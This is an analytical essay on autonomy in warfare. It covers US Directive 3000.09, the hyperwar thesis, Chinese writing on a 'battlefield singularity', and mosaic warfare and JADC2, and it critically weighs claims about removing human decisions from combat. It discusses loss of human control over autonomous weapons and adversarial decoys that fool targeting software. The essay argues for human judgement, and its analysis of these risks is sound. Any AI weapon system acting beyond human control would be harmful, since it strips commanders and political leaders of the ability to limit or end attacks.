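The Pentagon's main rules for autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed on 21 November 2012 (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive was meant to reduce accidental attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the causes it addresses include human error, coding mistakes, broken communications and enemy hacking. The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023.

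As Just Security explains, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous one that a person can stop. The same hardware can move between these categories. Just Security notes that Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack.

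The Department of Defense requires all of these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no fixed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. A captain who checks the airspace, sets the criteria and switches Aegis to Auto-Special may have exercised appropriate judgement even though nobody approves each shot. This flexibility makes sense for ship defence, but it makes a breach of the requirement hard to prove.

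US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The 2023 version exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases from sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target only objects, not people. It also exempts supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Phalanx and Aegis fit the exemption closely, whereas an autonomous weapon sent to search for tanks would need the senior review. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

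The directive defines weapons that act without further human intervention and sets out how officials may approve them. Its text therefore does not support the claim of a Pentagon official, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". As of July 2026, Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous weapon for attack.

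On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also requires an annual review, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The Pentagon had still not released the new version by late September, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, so the 2023 text remained the public policy.

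A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire, and that an adversary might provoke such an incident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The committee's draft bill would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

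More weapons are likely to fall under the directive. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want a new headquarters for the military's drones to begin operating by October 2027. Trump's memorandum requires military AI to be controllable and defines this as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It does not specify whether the correction must be possible before the weapon fires.

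## Hyperwar and the removal of human decisions

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are meant to preserve human judgement. In July 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general who had commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain predicted in "On Hyperwar" that human judgement would disappear from most of warfare. Their article appeared in *Proceedings*, the U.S. Naval Institute magazine that had introduced network-centric warfare 19 years earlier.

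John Allen and Amir Husain defined hyperwar as conflict in which "human decision making is almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so responses become nearly instantaneous. People would set broad goals, and machines would then plan, act and adapt, making thousands of decisions without further instructions.

The word "hyperwar" predates Allen and Husain, who note that in the Second World War it referred to fighting across the globe in many theatres at once. After the 1991 Gulf War, the American air planner John Warden used it for near-simultaneous attacks on all of an enemy's key points. Allen and Husain kept the idea of many things happening at once but made automated decisions the source of the speed.

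### Four claimed gains

The first expected gain was unlimited capacity for command. A headquarters has few experienced officers, and they have limited attention and need sleep. Software is easy to copy, so Allen and Husain expected "an infinite supply" of decisions at every level. This would clear the queue of questions facing the division commander in the earlier example. But running more copies of a program would increase the number of decisions without improving them.

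The second was simultaneous action. If a defender spreads 300 drones evenly across 30 sites, an attacker with 100 can outnumber it ten to one at any one site and leave before help arrives. Commanders have always tried to concentrate their forces like this. Allen and Husain thought machines could coordinate so many sensors and weapons at once that a small force could concentrate this way repeatedly. The attacker would still have to know where the defenders were.

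The third was simpler logistics, since robots need no food or medical rescue. Allen and Husain wrote that robots would mainly need energy and ammunition, but this leaves out spare parts, technicians, transport and the factories that replace losses.

The last gain, instant transfer of skills, is the most convincing. A human pilot takes years to train, but once a program has learned to fly well, engineers can copy it, along with its faults, into every aircraft of the same type. They can also replace it with another program before a different mission.

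### Two destroyers

Allen and Husain illustrated their argument with two short stories about an American destroyer. In the first, hackers enter the ship's systems unnoticed, blind its sensors and lock the crew out of its defences. A swarm of autonomous weapons then arrives in waves. Technicians free some of the defences, but the sailors cannot react in the seconds they have. The battle is over within minutes. The captain is badly wounded and cannot reach the officer in charge of damage control, so he orders the crew to abandon ship.

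In the second story, set in May 2027, software blocks the intrusion within microseconds. In less than a second it predicts that a physical attack will follow and warns the crew and the rest of the fleet. Within ten seconds the ship has automatically called the crew to battle stations. The captain puts on an augmented-reality headset, checks his weapons and releases a swarm of autonomous interceptors with a hand gesture. Software marks likely decoys as low priority. Three blasts still damage the ship, and the last starts fires and flooding, but damage-control software reroutes power within seconds and the ship survives. The captain later reflects that nearly every step that needed a human decision had put the ship at risk.

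The second ship has better cyber defences, new interceptors and automated damage control, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from removing people. The first crew was in trouble mainly because hackers had disabled its defences, and a faster captain could not have repaired them. The second captain still authorises the interceptors, and the story never shows his decision causing a hit.

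A bigger problem is that the software is right because Allen and Husain wrote the story that way, with one true alarm and no false ones. The software infers an attack from a computer intrusion, but most intrusions are probably spying or crime. If one serious intrusion in 1,000 precedes an attack, and the software flags that one along with 1 per cent of the others, about ten of its 11 alarms will be false.

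Other military writers have imagined different outcomes in stories, which can make a claim easier to picture but are not evidence for it. In one, published in Military Strategy Magazine, software reports with 98.7 per cent confidence that hostile drones are over the Baltics and recommends firing. The officer on duty asks troops on the ground to look first, because a mistake could start a wider war. Assuming the 98.7 per cent figure is accurate, the threshold used earlier for ship defence implies that she should wait if a mistaken shot would be more than about 76 times as bad as a missed attack. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, American leaders hand their defences to an AI system, its Chinese counterpart responds within 12 hours, and the two systems wreck almost all modern technology.

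### The study of tired judges

Allen and Husain also cited research to show that people decide badly when tired. They wrote that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had shown that a lack of glucose could make judges decide appeals incorrectly. This misdescribes the study, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), which Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso wrote. Kahneman edited the paper for the journal and popularised it in his book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

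Danziger and colleagues examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. The share of requests granted fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, and recovered after a food break. They did not measure glucose, and they suggested that rest or a better mood might also explain the recovery. They also did not show that any particular ruling was wrong.

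Critics doubted that tiredness had much to do with it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, found that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last, and they were less likely to get parole. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they allowed for this, but did not report whether it had weakened.

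*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) offered another explanation. Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a long case just before a break. In the original data, granting a request took 7.4 minutes on average and refusing one took 5.2. In his example, with five minutes left, only 12 per cent of the requests the judge would grant are short enough to start, compared with 46 per cent of those she would refuse. Since she would grant 36 per cent of all requests, she grants only about 13 per cent of those that still fit. The simulation therefore produced a decline much like the real one, but it assumed that judges have some idea of how long the next case will take, which Danziger and colleagues had denied. Without that assumption, the simulated drop was only about 15 per cent.

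Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, argues against using the study to promote AI in courts, because it makes judges look worse than the evidence warrants and almost any machine look like an improvement. The same argument applies to military officers. People do get tired, and *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, reports that neither the order nor the length of cases can explain its results. But this fatigue builds up over hours, while the destroyer's crew had seconds. An armed force can also deal with it by changing shifts.

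Husain was the founder and chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company, and Allen sat on its board, as their article disclosed. Husain writes in a later article, *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, that the company worked on air combat between groups of aircraft in 2018. He also led its joint venture with Boeing. These interests are a reason to give more weight to tests that others ran, though they do not make his predictions wrong.

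### Software in a dogfight

The best-known of these tests is the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA held in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew a simulated F-16. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then fought an experienced F-16 pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset. Husain gives the score as 5–1 to the software, though most accounts give 5–0. An equally good pilot would lose five fights in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, although the software faced only one pilot.

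The simulation also suited the program. Each fight was one against one, with guns only, and the program received its opponent's exact position, so it did not have to search or cope with a faulty sensor. It often attacked head-on at close range, which pilots avoid in training because they might collide. It could have won through faster reactions, better aim or taking risks that a human pilot would avoid. To find out how much speed contributed, DARPA would have had to slow the program to human reaction times and repeat the fights.

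DARPA then moved to real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights. In mock dogfights in September 2023, the X-62A faced a crewed F-16, and the two came within about 600 metres at roughly 1,900 kilometres an hour. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over. DARPA did not publish who won. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the programme. This supports Allen and Husain's claim that machines can acquire new skills quickly, though people still had to rework and check the code.

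In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab used a Gripen E fighter to test a program from the company Helsing in engagements beyond visual range. The program flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire, but the pilot made the final decision.

These results are good evidence that software can fly and aim in a dogfight at least as well as some skilled pilots. In each case, though, people had already decided that there would be a fight and who the opponent was.

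### The human as bottleneck

Husain later described how software might plan an entire battle. It would divide the battlefield into cells and estimate how strong each side could be in each cell within a set time, counting every weapon that could reach it. It would then look for the moves that did the most damage for the least movement and loss, and improve by playing against itself millions of times. No human staff could keep recalculating thousands of cells. Husain concluded that the OODA loop could "collapse on itself" and that a small force run by AI could always outmanoeuvre a larger one at critical points. But the program's estimates would depend on the reports it received, and at the Euphrates bridge in 2003 it would have missed most of the Iraqi force because nobody had reported it.

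The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* argues more narrowly for faster decisions, starting with cyber defence. Software can make observing and orienting almost instantaneous, but the cycle runs at human speed as long as a person decides, which the article accepts for most military work. According to an industry tracker it cites, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025 and a day in 2026. Cyberattacks also involve no flight time, so waiting for approval can take up much of the time a defender has to respond. The program that blocks the hackers is therefore the most believable part of the second destroyer story.

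When weapons have to travel, approval takes up a much smaller share of the time, as in the earlier Scud example. But a single attack can involve both long and short deadlines. Drones flying at 50 metres a second need more than 13 minutes to reach a target 40 kilometres away, which leaves time for an officer to order the attack. If they meet equally fast enemy drones head-on and first detect them 100 metres away, they have one second to respond. Only software can react that quickly, so the officer can order the attack and leave that response to the software.

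Allen and Husain were more cautious elsewhere. In August 2017 Husain told Fifth Domain, a news site on cyber warfare, that reducing human control too far too soon would compromise safety, but that keeping too much would leave a force vulnerable to faster opponents. He thought firing might still require a person for the foreseeable future, especially in peacetime or small conflicts. In 2018 he and Allen wrote in a second article for the U.S. Naval Institute that hyperwar also came from faster intelligence analysis and decision support, not from autonomous weapons alone. This broader account is more plausible than the original definition but doesn't fit it, because a decision support system leaves the decision to a person.

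### Deception and unfamiliar situations

The destroyer's software identified the decoys correctly, but a real enemy would design decoys to fool it. A painted pattern that makes a program mistake a lorry for a tank will probably fool every drone that runs the program, but it would fool only some of a thousand human gunners. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this problem "algorithmic monoculture", in which everyone relies on the same models and nobody is left to recognise what the models miss.

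People also fall for decoys, as aircrews did when they hunted Scuds in 1991. When engineers discover how a decoy fools a program, they can correct every copy at once. The correction helps in the next battle, but may come too late in one that lasts a few minutes.

Good performance on difficult tasks is also a poor guide to how software will handle something new. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* gives the example of Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had managed. Human experts rarely have records like this, so an officer's usual ways of judging subordinates may mislead him about a machine.

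### Commander's intent as the last order

In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, takes the argument for hyperwar further. He expects AI to match people at every mental task by 2035 at the latest. He thinks any force that still keeps people in or even on the loop after that will lose, because combat will have passed the "battlefield singularity", a term Chinese military writers also use.

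Lacey imagines software agents at every level of command. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones attacking the first, tactical agents can reassign some of the rest. If the whole swarm is lost, a more senior agent can send drones from elsewhere. The agents keep rewriting themselves as they learn which attacks work. All of them follow the commander's intent, which Lacey calls "humanity's last order" because it guides them for the rest of the war.

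Lacey expects this order to be tens of thousands of pages long. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 83 eight-hour days to read 20,000 pages. Any two pages might conflict, and there are almost 200 million pairs. Officers would write the order with AI and test it in thousands of simulations, so they would depend on software to check the order meant to control the software. In Marine Corps doctrine, the intent could be short because a lieutenant who found the hill empty could see that his task no longer served its purpose. Lacey's order would have to include much of that understanding, along with moral limits that earlier war plans could leave to human commanders.

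Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, also want people to make their choices earlier, because they think approving or vetoing a single strike comes too late to give real control. This can work for choices officers can foresee, such as which buildings to spare, but it works less well for political aims, which often change during a war. If the enemy offers a ceasefire after six hours, someone has to decide whether the offer is genuine and whether to stop fighting. Lacey accepts that the losing side may refuse to admit defeat, and that soldiers may then have to fight on the ground. Allen and Husain worried in 2018 that leaders might find wars easier to justify if they lost machines instead of people.

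Lacey also admits that AI may fail outside its training data, which is one reason he still wants well-trained human forces. He wants staff officers to understand war better than any earlier staff, because they must write the intent beforehand and the decisive battles will be over before anyone can learn from them. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that commanders develop judgement through practice, and that relying on AI erodes that judgement. Lacey's officers would have little chance to practise in a war fought by machines, and could practise in exercises only if they switched off some of the software.

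Lacey insists that people must decide whether to start a war, because of past false nuclear alarms. But he also wants military systems to defend themselves without permission if an enemy attacks first, so the software would have to determine whether a war had begun. American duty officers had to make the same judgment in June 1980, but they had several minutes to question what their screens showed.

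## The Chinese discussion of a battlefield singularity

Most Western readers learned Lacey's phrase "battlefield singularity" from *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Kania wrote that "certain PLA thinkers" expected combat to become too fast for human thought. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces.

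She identifies only one of these thinkers in her endnotes. All four notes on the idea cite the same article, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game", by Chen Hanghui of the Army Command College in Nanjing. China Military Online, the armed forces' news website, carried it on 18 March 2016. Kania cites other officers on the need for faster decisions, but she doesn't credit any of them with the word "singularity".

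### How the singularity is supposed to arrive

Chen used the word *qidian* (奇点), which futurists also use for the moment when machines become more intelligent than people, but his claim was about the pace of combat. He expected AI and closer links between people and machines to speed it up until the human brain could no longer handle the changing situation. Commanders then "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines", in the translation Scharre gives in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*.

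Suppose a colonel needs ten minutes to understand a new situation. If the situation changes once an hour, his understanding is current for 50 minutes of every hour. If it changes every 12 minutes, his understanding is current for two minutes in 12, and if it changes every eight minutes, he never catches up.

The threshold depends on the decision. A ship's crew with seven seconds to identify a missile crossed it decades ago, but a general choosing which city to attack next may have days, even if his drones are fast. A whole battlefield therefore seems unlikely to reach the singularity all at once.

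Chen also expected armies to reorganise, with machines doing most of the fighting and people becoming planners, administrators and commanders. Scharre explains why machines might make this possible. A person can direct only a few subordinates at once, so military units usually consist of three to five smaller ones. If each commander directs four units, an order needs five steps to reach 1,024 squads, or 50 minutes at ten minutes per step. Software could send the order to every squad directly.

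In Kania's summary, the commanders Chen describes would stay on the loop, keeping the final say without taking part in each decision. But a supervisor who can't follow the battle can't tell which decision to stop. He could still halt everything, as an operator can order Phalanx to hold fire, but during an attack that might be the worst choice.

### The lesson of AlphaGo

On 15 March 2016, three days before Chen's article appeared, the program AlphaGo completed a 4–1 win over Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. According to Kania, the result prompted high-level seminars in the PLA and influenced its thinking about AI more than any war had. By early April the journal *China Military Science* had summarised a workshop on the match attended by scholars from the PLA's main academies. In May 2017 AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, and Sixth Tone's opinion article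 *How AI Will Kickstart a National Defense Revolution* used his defeat to introduce its case for a revolution in defence. The next month two writers in *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a commander.

AlphaGo was good evidence that software could find strong plans that experts had missed, but poor evidence about speed. Go players take turns, so AlphaGo could not move twice while Lee was thinking, however quickly it decided. Both players had the same time allowance, and AlphaGo won by choosing better moves.

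Go also differs from war in that both players see the whole board and the rules never change. A later program, AlphaZero, learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) reports that some Chinese military writers concluded from this that AI could learn to predict future wars without human experience of war. But AlphaZero practised under exactly the same rules as real games, whereas a war simulator follows rules that its designers have partly guessed. A program that practised in a simulation like the American exercise Unified Vision 2001, for example, would learn that burying missiles does not protect them.

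Even at Go, strong programs have weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally outplays the best professionals. He used a tactic that researchers had found by training another program to exploit the first one's weaknesses. An armed force should expect its enemies to look for similar weaknesses in its own systems.

### Intelligentized warfare

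Chinese officers discuss the singularity as a possible result of *intelligentized warfare* (*zhinenghua*, 智能化), in which AI would matter as much as information technology does in today's *informatized warfare* (*xinxihua*, 信息化). For example, a network that now shows a commander a column of lorries might also include software that estimates what they are carrying and proposes which unit should attack them.

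Major General Wang Kebin, whom Kania cites, described three steps, from digitalization to networks to intelligentization. The PLA's networks had begun to produce more data than its staffs could use, much the same problem Gunderson saw in American forces. AI was supposed to process that data.

The PLA had also been late to adopt military computer networks, and its leaders feared falling another generation behind the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" But the leaders also hoped a change of technology would let them pull ahead, which Liu compared to overtaking on a bend.

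A 2021 article in PLA Daily used figures for the OODA loop in five wars to argue for speed. It concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience already looked slow-witted. The table lists the article's figures alongside the length of each war.

| War | OODA cycle, according to the article | Length of the war |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days | 6 weeks |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours | 11 weeks |
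| Afghanistan, from 2001 | 19 minutes | Nearly 20 years |
| Iraq, from 2003 | 10 minutes | Nearly 9 years, to the American withdrawal |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost real time | 6 weeks |

The cycle shrinks more than 400-fold between 1991 and 2003, but the wars do not get shorter. The later figures probably describe strikes on single targets, since no division could plan and carry out an operation in ten minutes. In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan could strike so quickly because its Turkish-built TB2 drones carried both the camera and the missile. People operated those drones and decided when to fire, so this case is evidence for putting sensors and weapons together but little evidence for removing people.

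Some Chinese academics doubt that AI will start a new stage of warfare. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The influence of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance"), Jia and Wang (2020) described current AI as a tool that processes data according to explicit rules. They agreed that it speeds up the "Boyd cycle", makes individual units more capable and allows less centralised networks. But they expected the outcome to be informatized war with smarter units. They also thought that AI would leave nuclear deterrence intact and might help preserve a fragile balance between the great powers.

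### Speculation, policy and equipment

Chen taught at a command college, and his article does not commit the PLA to anything. In 2017 Kania found no sign of a formal Chinese strategy for military AI, and she thought technical officers and commanders probably disagreed about it. The government's AI development plan of July 2017 mentioned several military uses, including war-gaming, equipment and help with command decisions, which can leave the decision to the commander.

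Official interest in intelligentization has grown since then. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as on the horizon, and Kania (2021) wrote in *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs* that Chinese military leaders believed the form of warfare was changing. Takagi counts three uses of "intelligentization" by President Xi Jinping at the 2022 Communist Party congress and none at the 2017 congress. The 2017 count seems to be a mistake, because Xi's report that year called for faster military intelligentization.

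The PLA may still not have made a battlefield singularity the basis of its planning. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a study from a Taiwanese defence institute, Chai and Hsieh (2024) wrote that the PLA might change its guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. Even that change would commit the PLA only to using AI widely, and would not show that Chinese leaders expected or wanted a singularity.

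Evidence about equipment is thinner. Kania found many research projects, some modest applications, such as video analysis of training exercises, and a patent for a system that lets one person control several drones. She could not judge from public sources how advanced the PLA's command software was. In 2021 the American research organisation CNA still described the PLA as "conceptualizing" a battlefield dominated by AI, in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021). Chai and Hsieh did not expect China to catch up with the United States in military AI soon, partly because of American restrictions on technology. But they thought it could compensate with new tactics or by concentrating on particular kinds of operation.

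None of these accounts describes a Chinese system that runs a battle without people. The PLA could be hiding one, but Chen's article is not evidence that it is.

### Doubts in the military newspaper

Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, examined all roughly 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published in 2023. He found that 132 discussed military AI. Forty proposed using it in decision-making, more than for any other purpose he counted.

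Some writers expected AI to take over command in three phases. At first, commanders would consult it about similar wars in history. Then it would write whole operational plans, and finally it would dominate decisions from planning through to combat. These writers cited its high scores in American law and biology exams as evidence that it might outperform most commanders. But a general can't check a program's plan against known answers, as an examiner can, and may find out that the plan was bad only when it fails.

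Other articles in Takagi's survey doubted that the PLA could train such a program. Machine learning often depends on *labelled* data, examples that someone has marked with the correct answer. Intercepted messages and reconnaissance pictures arrive without labels, and the enemy deliberately mixes false information with true. China has also not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Kania thought this lack of combat experience made simulations more attractive to the PLA, but it also leaves the PLA less evidence for checking whether they are realistic.

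Several writers worried about losing control, and some feared that military operations would outpace political leaders and turn a crisis into an unintended war. One wanted a person in the loop to keep AI within the law. In 2017, Kania had noticed relatively little Chinese discussion of legal and ethical limits, so either the debate had widened by 2023 or more of it had become visible.

An earlier article in PLA Daily (2020) described a hypothetical, fully automated battlefield on which AI quickly picks out targets, from missile silos to aircraft carriers, and plans strikes on them. Because this would leave the opponent very little time to respond, each side would have more reason to strike first. The writer also warned that human supervision could weaken or disappear, and that misjudgements by autonomous systems at the strategic level could be devastating. Opponents of launch on warning had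 made much the same argument in the 1980s about the short time missiles left for decisions.

According to Takagi, the PLA understands these problems but is betting that AI will create new forms of war in which they matter less. One article compared them to the horse manure that once covered London's streets, which disappeared when cars replaced horses. The comparison is weak because nobody was trying to make cars fail, while an enemy who benefits from false data will keep supplying it in any new form of war.

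Takagi's survey covers one year of one official newspaper. It shows what the newspaper's editors allowed officers to discuss, but commanders may think differently in private, and engineers may be building something else.

### Delegating to machines under Party control

American doctrine in the 1980s tried to gain speed by trusting junior officers, but Kania says the PLA prefers to keep decisions at the top. New communications systems had even strengthened the habit of *skip-echelon command*, in which a senior commander bypasses the officers below him to direct a small unit or a single weapon.

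AI could fit this system well. A general who does not trust his captains might let software direct their companies according to his plan, gaining speed without giving junior officers more freedom. In the earlier example of the undefended bridge, the captain would not need to ask permission or use his own judgement, because the software would already have sent him an order. If nobody had told the software about the bridge, only the captain could notice the opportunity, and he would have little practice in acting on such opportunities.

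The same distrust could also lead the PLA to reject autonomous systems. The PLA serves the Communist Party, which prizes political loyalty, and its leaders may not want to hand power to unpredictable software. In 2017 the technology company Tencent withdrew two chatbots after they criticised the Party. Kania therefore thought central control could push the PLA either towards AI or away from it. She expected the PLA to be less attached than the United States to keeping people fully in the loop, but did not expect full autonomy soon.

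China's public position is that people must stay in charge of military AI. On 11 March 2026 a spokesman for China's Ministry of National Defense, in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* ("Human Primacy Must Be Upheld in Military Applications of AI"), warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He was answering a question about American use of AI in Venezuela and Iran, and it is easier to criticise another country's conduct than to accept limits on one's own. "Human primacy" could also mean either that people approve each attack or that they supervise thousands of them.

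### How the idea came back to the United States

Thomas Adams had predicted much the same in the United States in 2001, 15 years before Chen. Kania also notes that Chinese writers took the OODA loop and most of their ideas about combining people and machines from American sources. Chen's article may therefore owe much to American military thought, although Kania does not trace where Chen got the idea.

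American writers then used the Chinese discussion as evidence of what China might do. Scharre, who also wrote the preface to Kania's report, quotes Chen as an example of speculation by "some Chinese military scholars" and links his singularity to Allen and Husain's hyperwar. Scharre fears that leaders might still choose to start a war but lose the ability to limit or end it, though he considers this unlikely in the near or medium term. Lacey, by contrast, wants armed forces to prepare for the singularity now.

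Writers on each side also cite the other's programmes as a reason to hurry. Kania recommended that the United States respond to Chinese progress with more research funding and a long-term national strategy, while looking for ways to reduce the risks of an arms race. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most mental work. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), an article from *PLA Daily*, cites that recommendation and observes that Americans often invoke China as a reason to race. Hu Xiaofeng, who co-wrote the article, had lectured on DARPA's Deep Green in 2016.

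Chinese writers use American documents in the same way. Colonel Liu Xiaoguang lists the Pentagon's AI strategy, an American research plan and a 2009 roadmap for uncrewed systems as evidence that the major powers are competing for the initiative in intelligent warfare. In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US military AI on China–US strategic stability"), Ding and Jiang (2025) argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely and could set off an arms race. They want China to promote international rules and cooperate with the United States, but also to greatly improve its ability to fight intelligentized wars. An American analyst could cite that last recommendation as a reason for the United States to move faster.

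## Decision advantage in US programmes since 2017

In August 2017, DARPA proposed a way to confuse an opponent that depended less on speed. It wanted the armed forces to stop spending decades on a few elaborate systems and instead keep buying simpler ones, like the tiles of a mosaic (DARPA, 2017). In this *mosaic warfare*, a commander would pick crewed and uncrewed systems from a list and combine them into a battle plan, as Magnuson explained in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (2018).

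In *Mosaic Warfare*, Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) expanded this into a broader theory called *decision-centric warfare*. They wrote the study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. DARPA sponsored it, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office behind the original idea.

### More options, more possibilities

Clark and colleagues wanted to split some large, expensive units into smaller ones with one or two functions each. For example, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. The commander could combine the units differently for each task, and even recombine them during one, so the enemy would find it hard to tell what the force was about to do.

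They took their reasoning from Boyd. They thought so many satellites and other sensors were in use that neither side could stop the other from observing it, so they targeted the enemy's orientation. If Red needs five minutes to think through each way Blue might attack, it is ready for three possible attacks after 15 minutes, and a Blue headquarters that takes half an hour to decide is too slow. With 12 possible attacks, Red needs an hour, and the same headquarters finishes well before it without deciding any faster. But Red could also prepare for only the two most dangerous attacks, or keep a reserve and wait.

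Clark and colleagues scored a force's complexity by counting the ways to combine a sensor, a command centre and a weapon into a kill chain, then taking the natural logarithm of that count. Three destroyers that each use only their own radar, command centre and missiles can form three kill chains. If the same nine components are on nine separate vessels, and any can work with any other, they can form 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, which raises the score from 1.1 to 3.3.

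This count exaggerates Red's problem. The nine vessels have no more missiles than the destroyers had, and one good missile defence might stop all 27 chains. Sinking the three command vessels would break every chain. The vessels also depend on radio links. If jamming cuts each link half the time, a chain that needs two links survives one time in four, which leaves about seven of the 27 on average. Jamming would leave the destroyers' three chains intact because they need no links.

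Clark and colleagues warned that confusing an opponent could lead it to strike first, because its leaders might mistake an unfamiliar, scattered American force for the start of an attack or for weakness.

### Command by auction

No staff could keep matching hundreds of small units to tasks by hand, so Clark and colleagues proposed that software do it. The commander sets the tasks and estimates the enemy's strength. The units "bid" for each task according to their position and equipment, and the software combines the best bids into a few plans for the commander to choose from. Human staffs would issue the orders at first, though the software might eventually take over that job too.

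If jamming divided the force, each junior commander would take over the units he could still reach. Clark and colleagues contrasted this with network-centric warfare, which they described as centralising decisions. That description is unfair to Alberts and colleagues, who expected better-informed juniors to need fewer orders. The two approaches do differ in engineering, because Clark and colleagues would let the chain of command change to fit whatever links survive, instead of building a network to fit the chain of command. They also had less faith in unaided junior officers than the Marine Corps did in 1989. They thought that without a planning staff, such officers would decide badly or fall back on predictable habits.

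### The CSBA wargames

CSBA compared the two kinds of force in three wargames set around 2035. In the hardest game, American forces had to break up a network of radars and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya. One team had the force the Pentagon planned to buy, and the other had a mosaic force of roughly equal strength.

The mosaic side reached its objectives after two of the game's three phases, while the traditional side never did. The mosaic side lost more units, but most were small or uncrewed, and its losses cost less than a third as much as the traditional side's. It also planned faster. The traditional side spent so long on its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

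CSBA scripted the enemy's actions in its games, though referees could adjust them. With no one playing the enemy, the games could not test the theory's central claim that complexity confuses an opponent. Clark and colleagues acknowledged this and called for games with a live Red team.

The comparison of planning speed also has problems. The mosaic side had more players and was the only side with planning software. CSBA also assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of supply, communications, autonomous vehicles and the control software. In the third game, the traditional team narrowed the gap in the number of actions by delegating more to subordinates, the method AirLand Battle relied on.

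Players mostly accepted the software's plans without much questioning. Clark and colleagues took this as evidence that commanders can come to trust such a system, but admitted that their simplified version gave players little to question. Because the players couldn't examine the plans, their acceptance doesn't show that the plans were good.

### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

The Pentagon began a larger effort, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (JADC2), in 2019, and later added "Combined" to the name (CJADC2) to include allies. The aim is to connect selected forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Software would recommend a suitable ship, aircraft or battery to a commander for a given target, much as a ride-hailing app finds a nearby driver.

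GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes the "swivel chair" work the effort is supposed to end, in which an analyst reads data from one system and types it into another. If a report passes through three such transfers at four minutes each, linking the systems saves 12 minutes, which a commander can use to strike sooner or to check the target.

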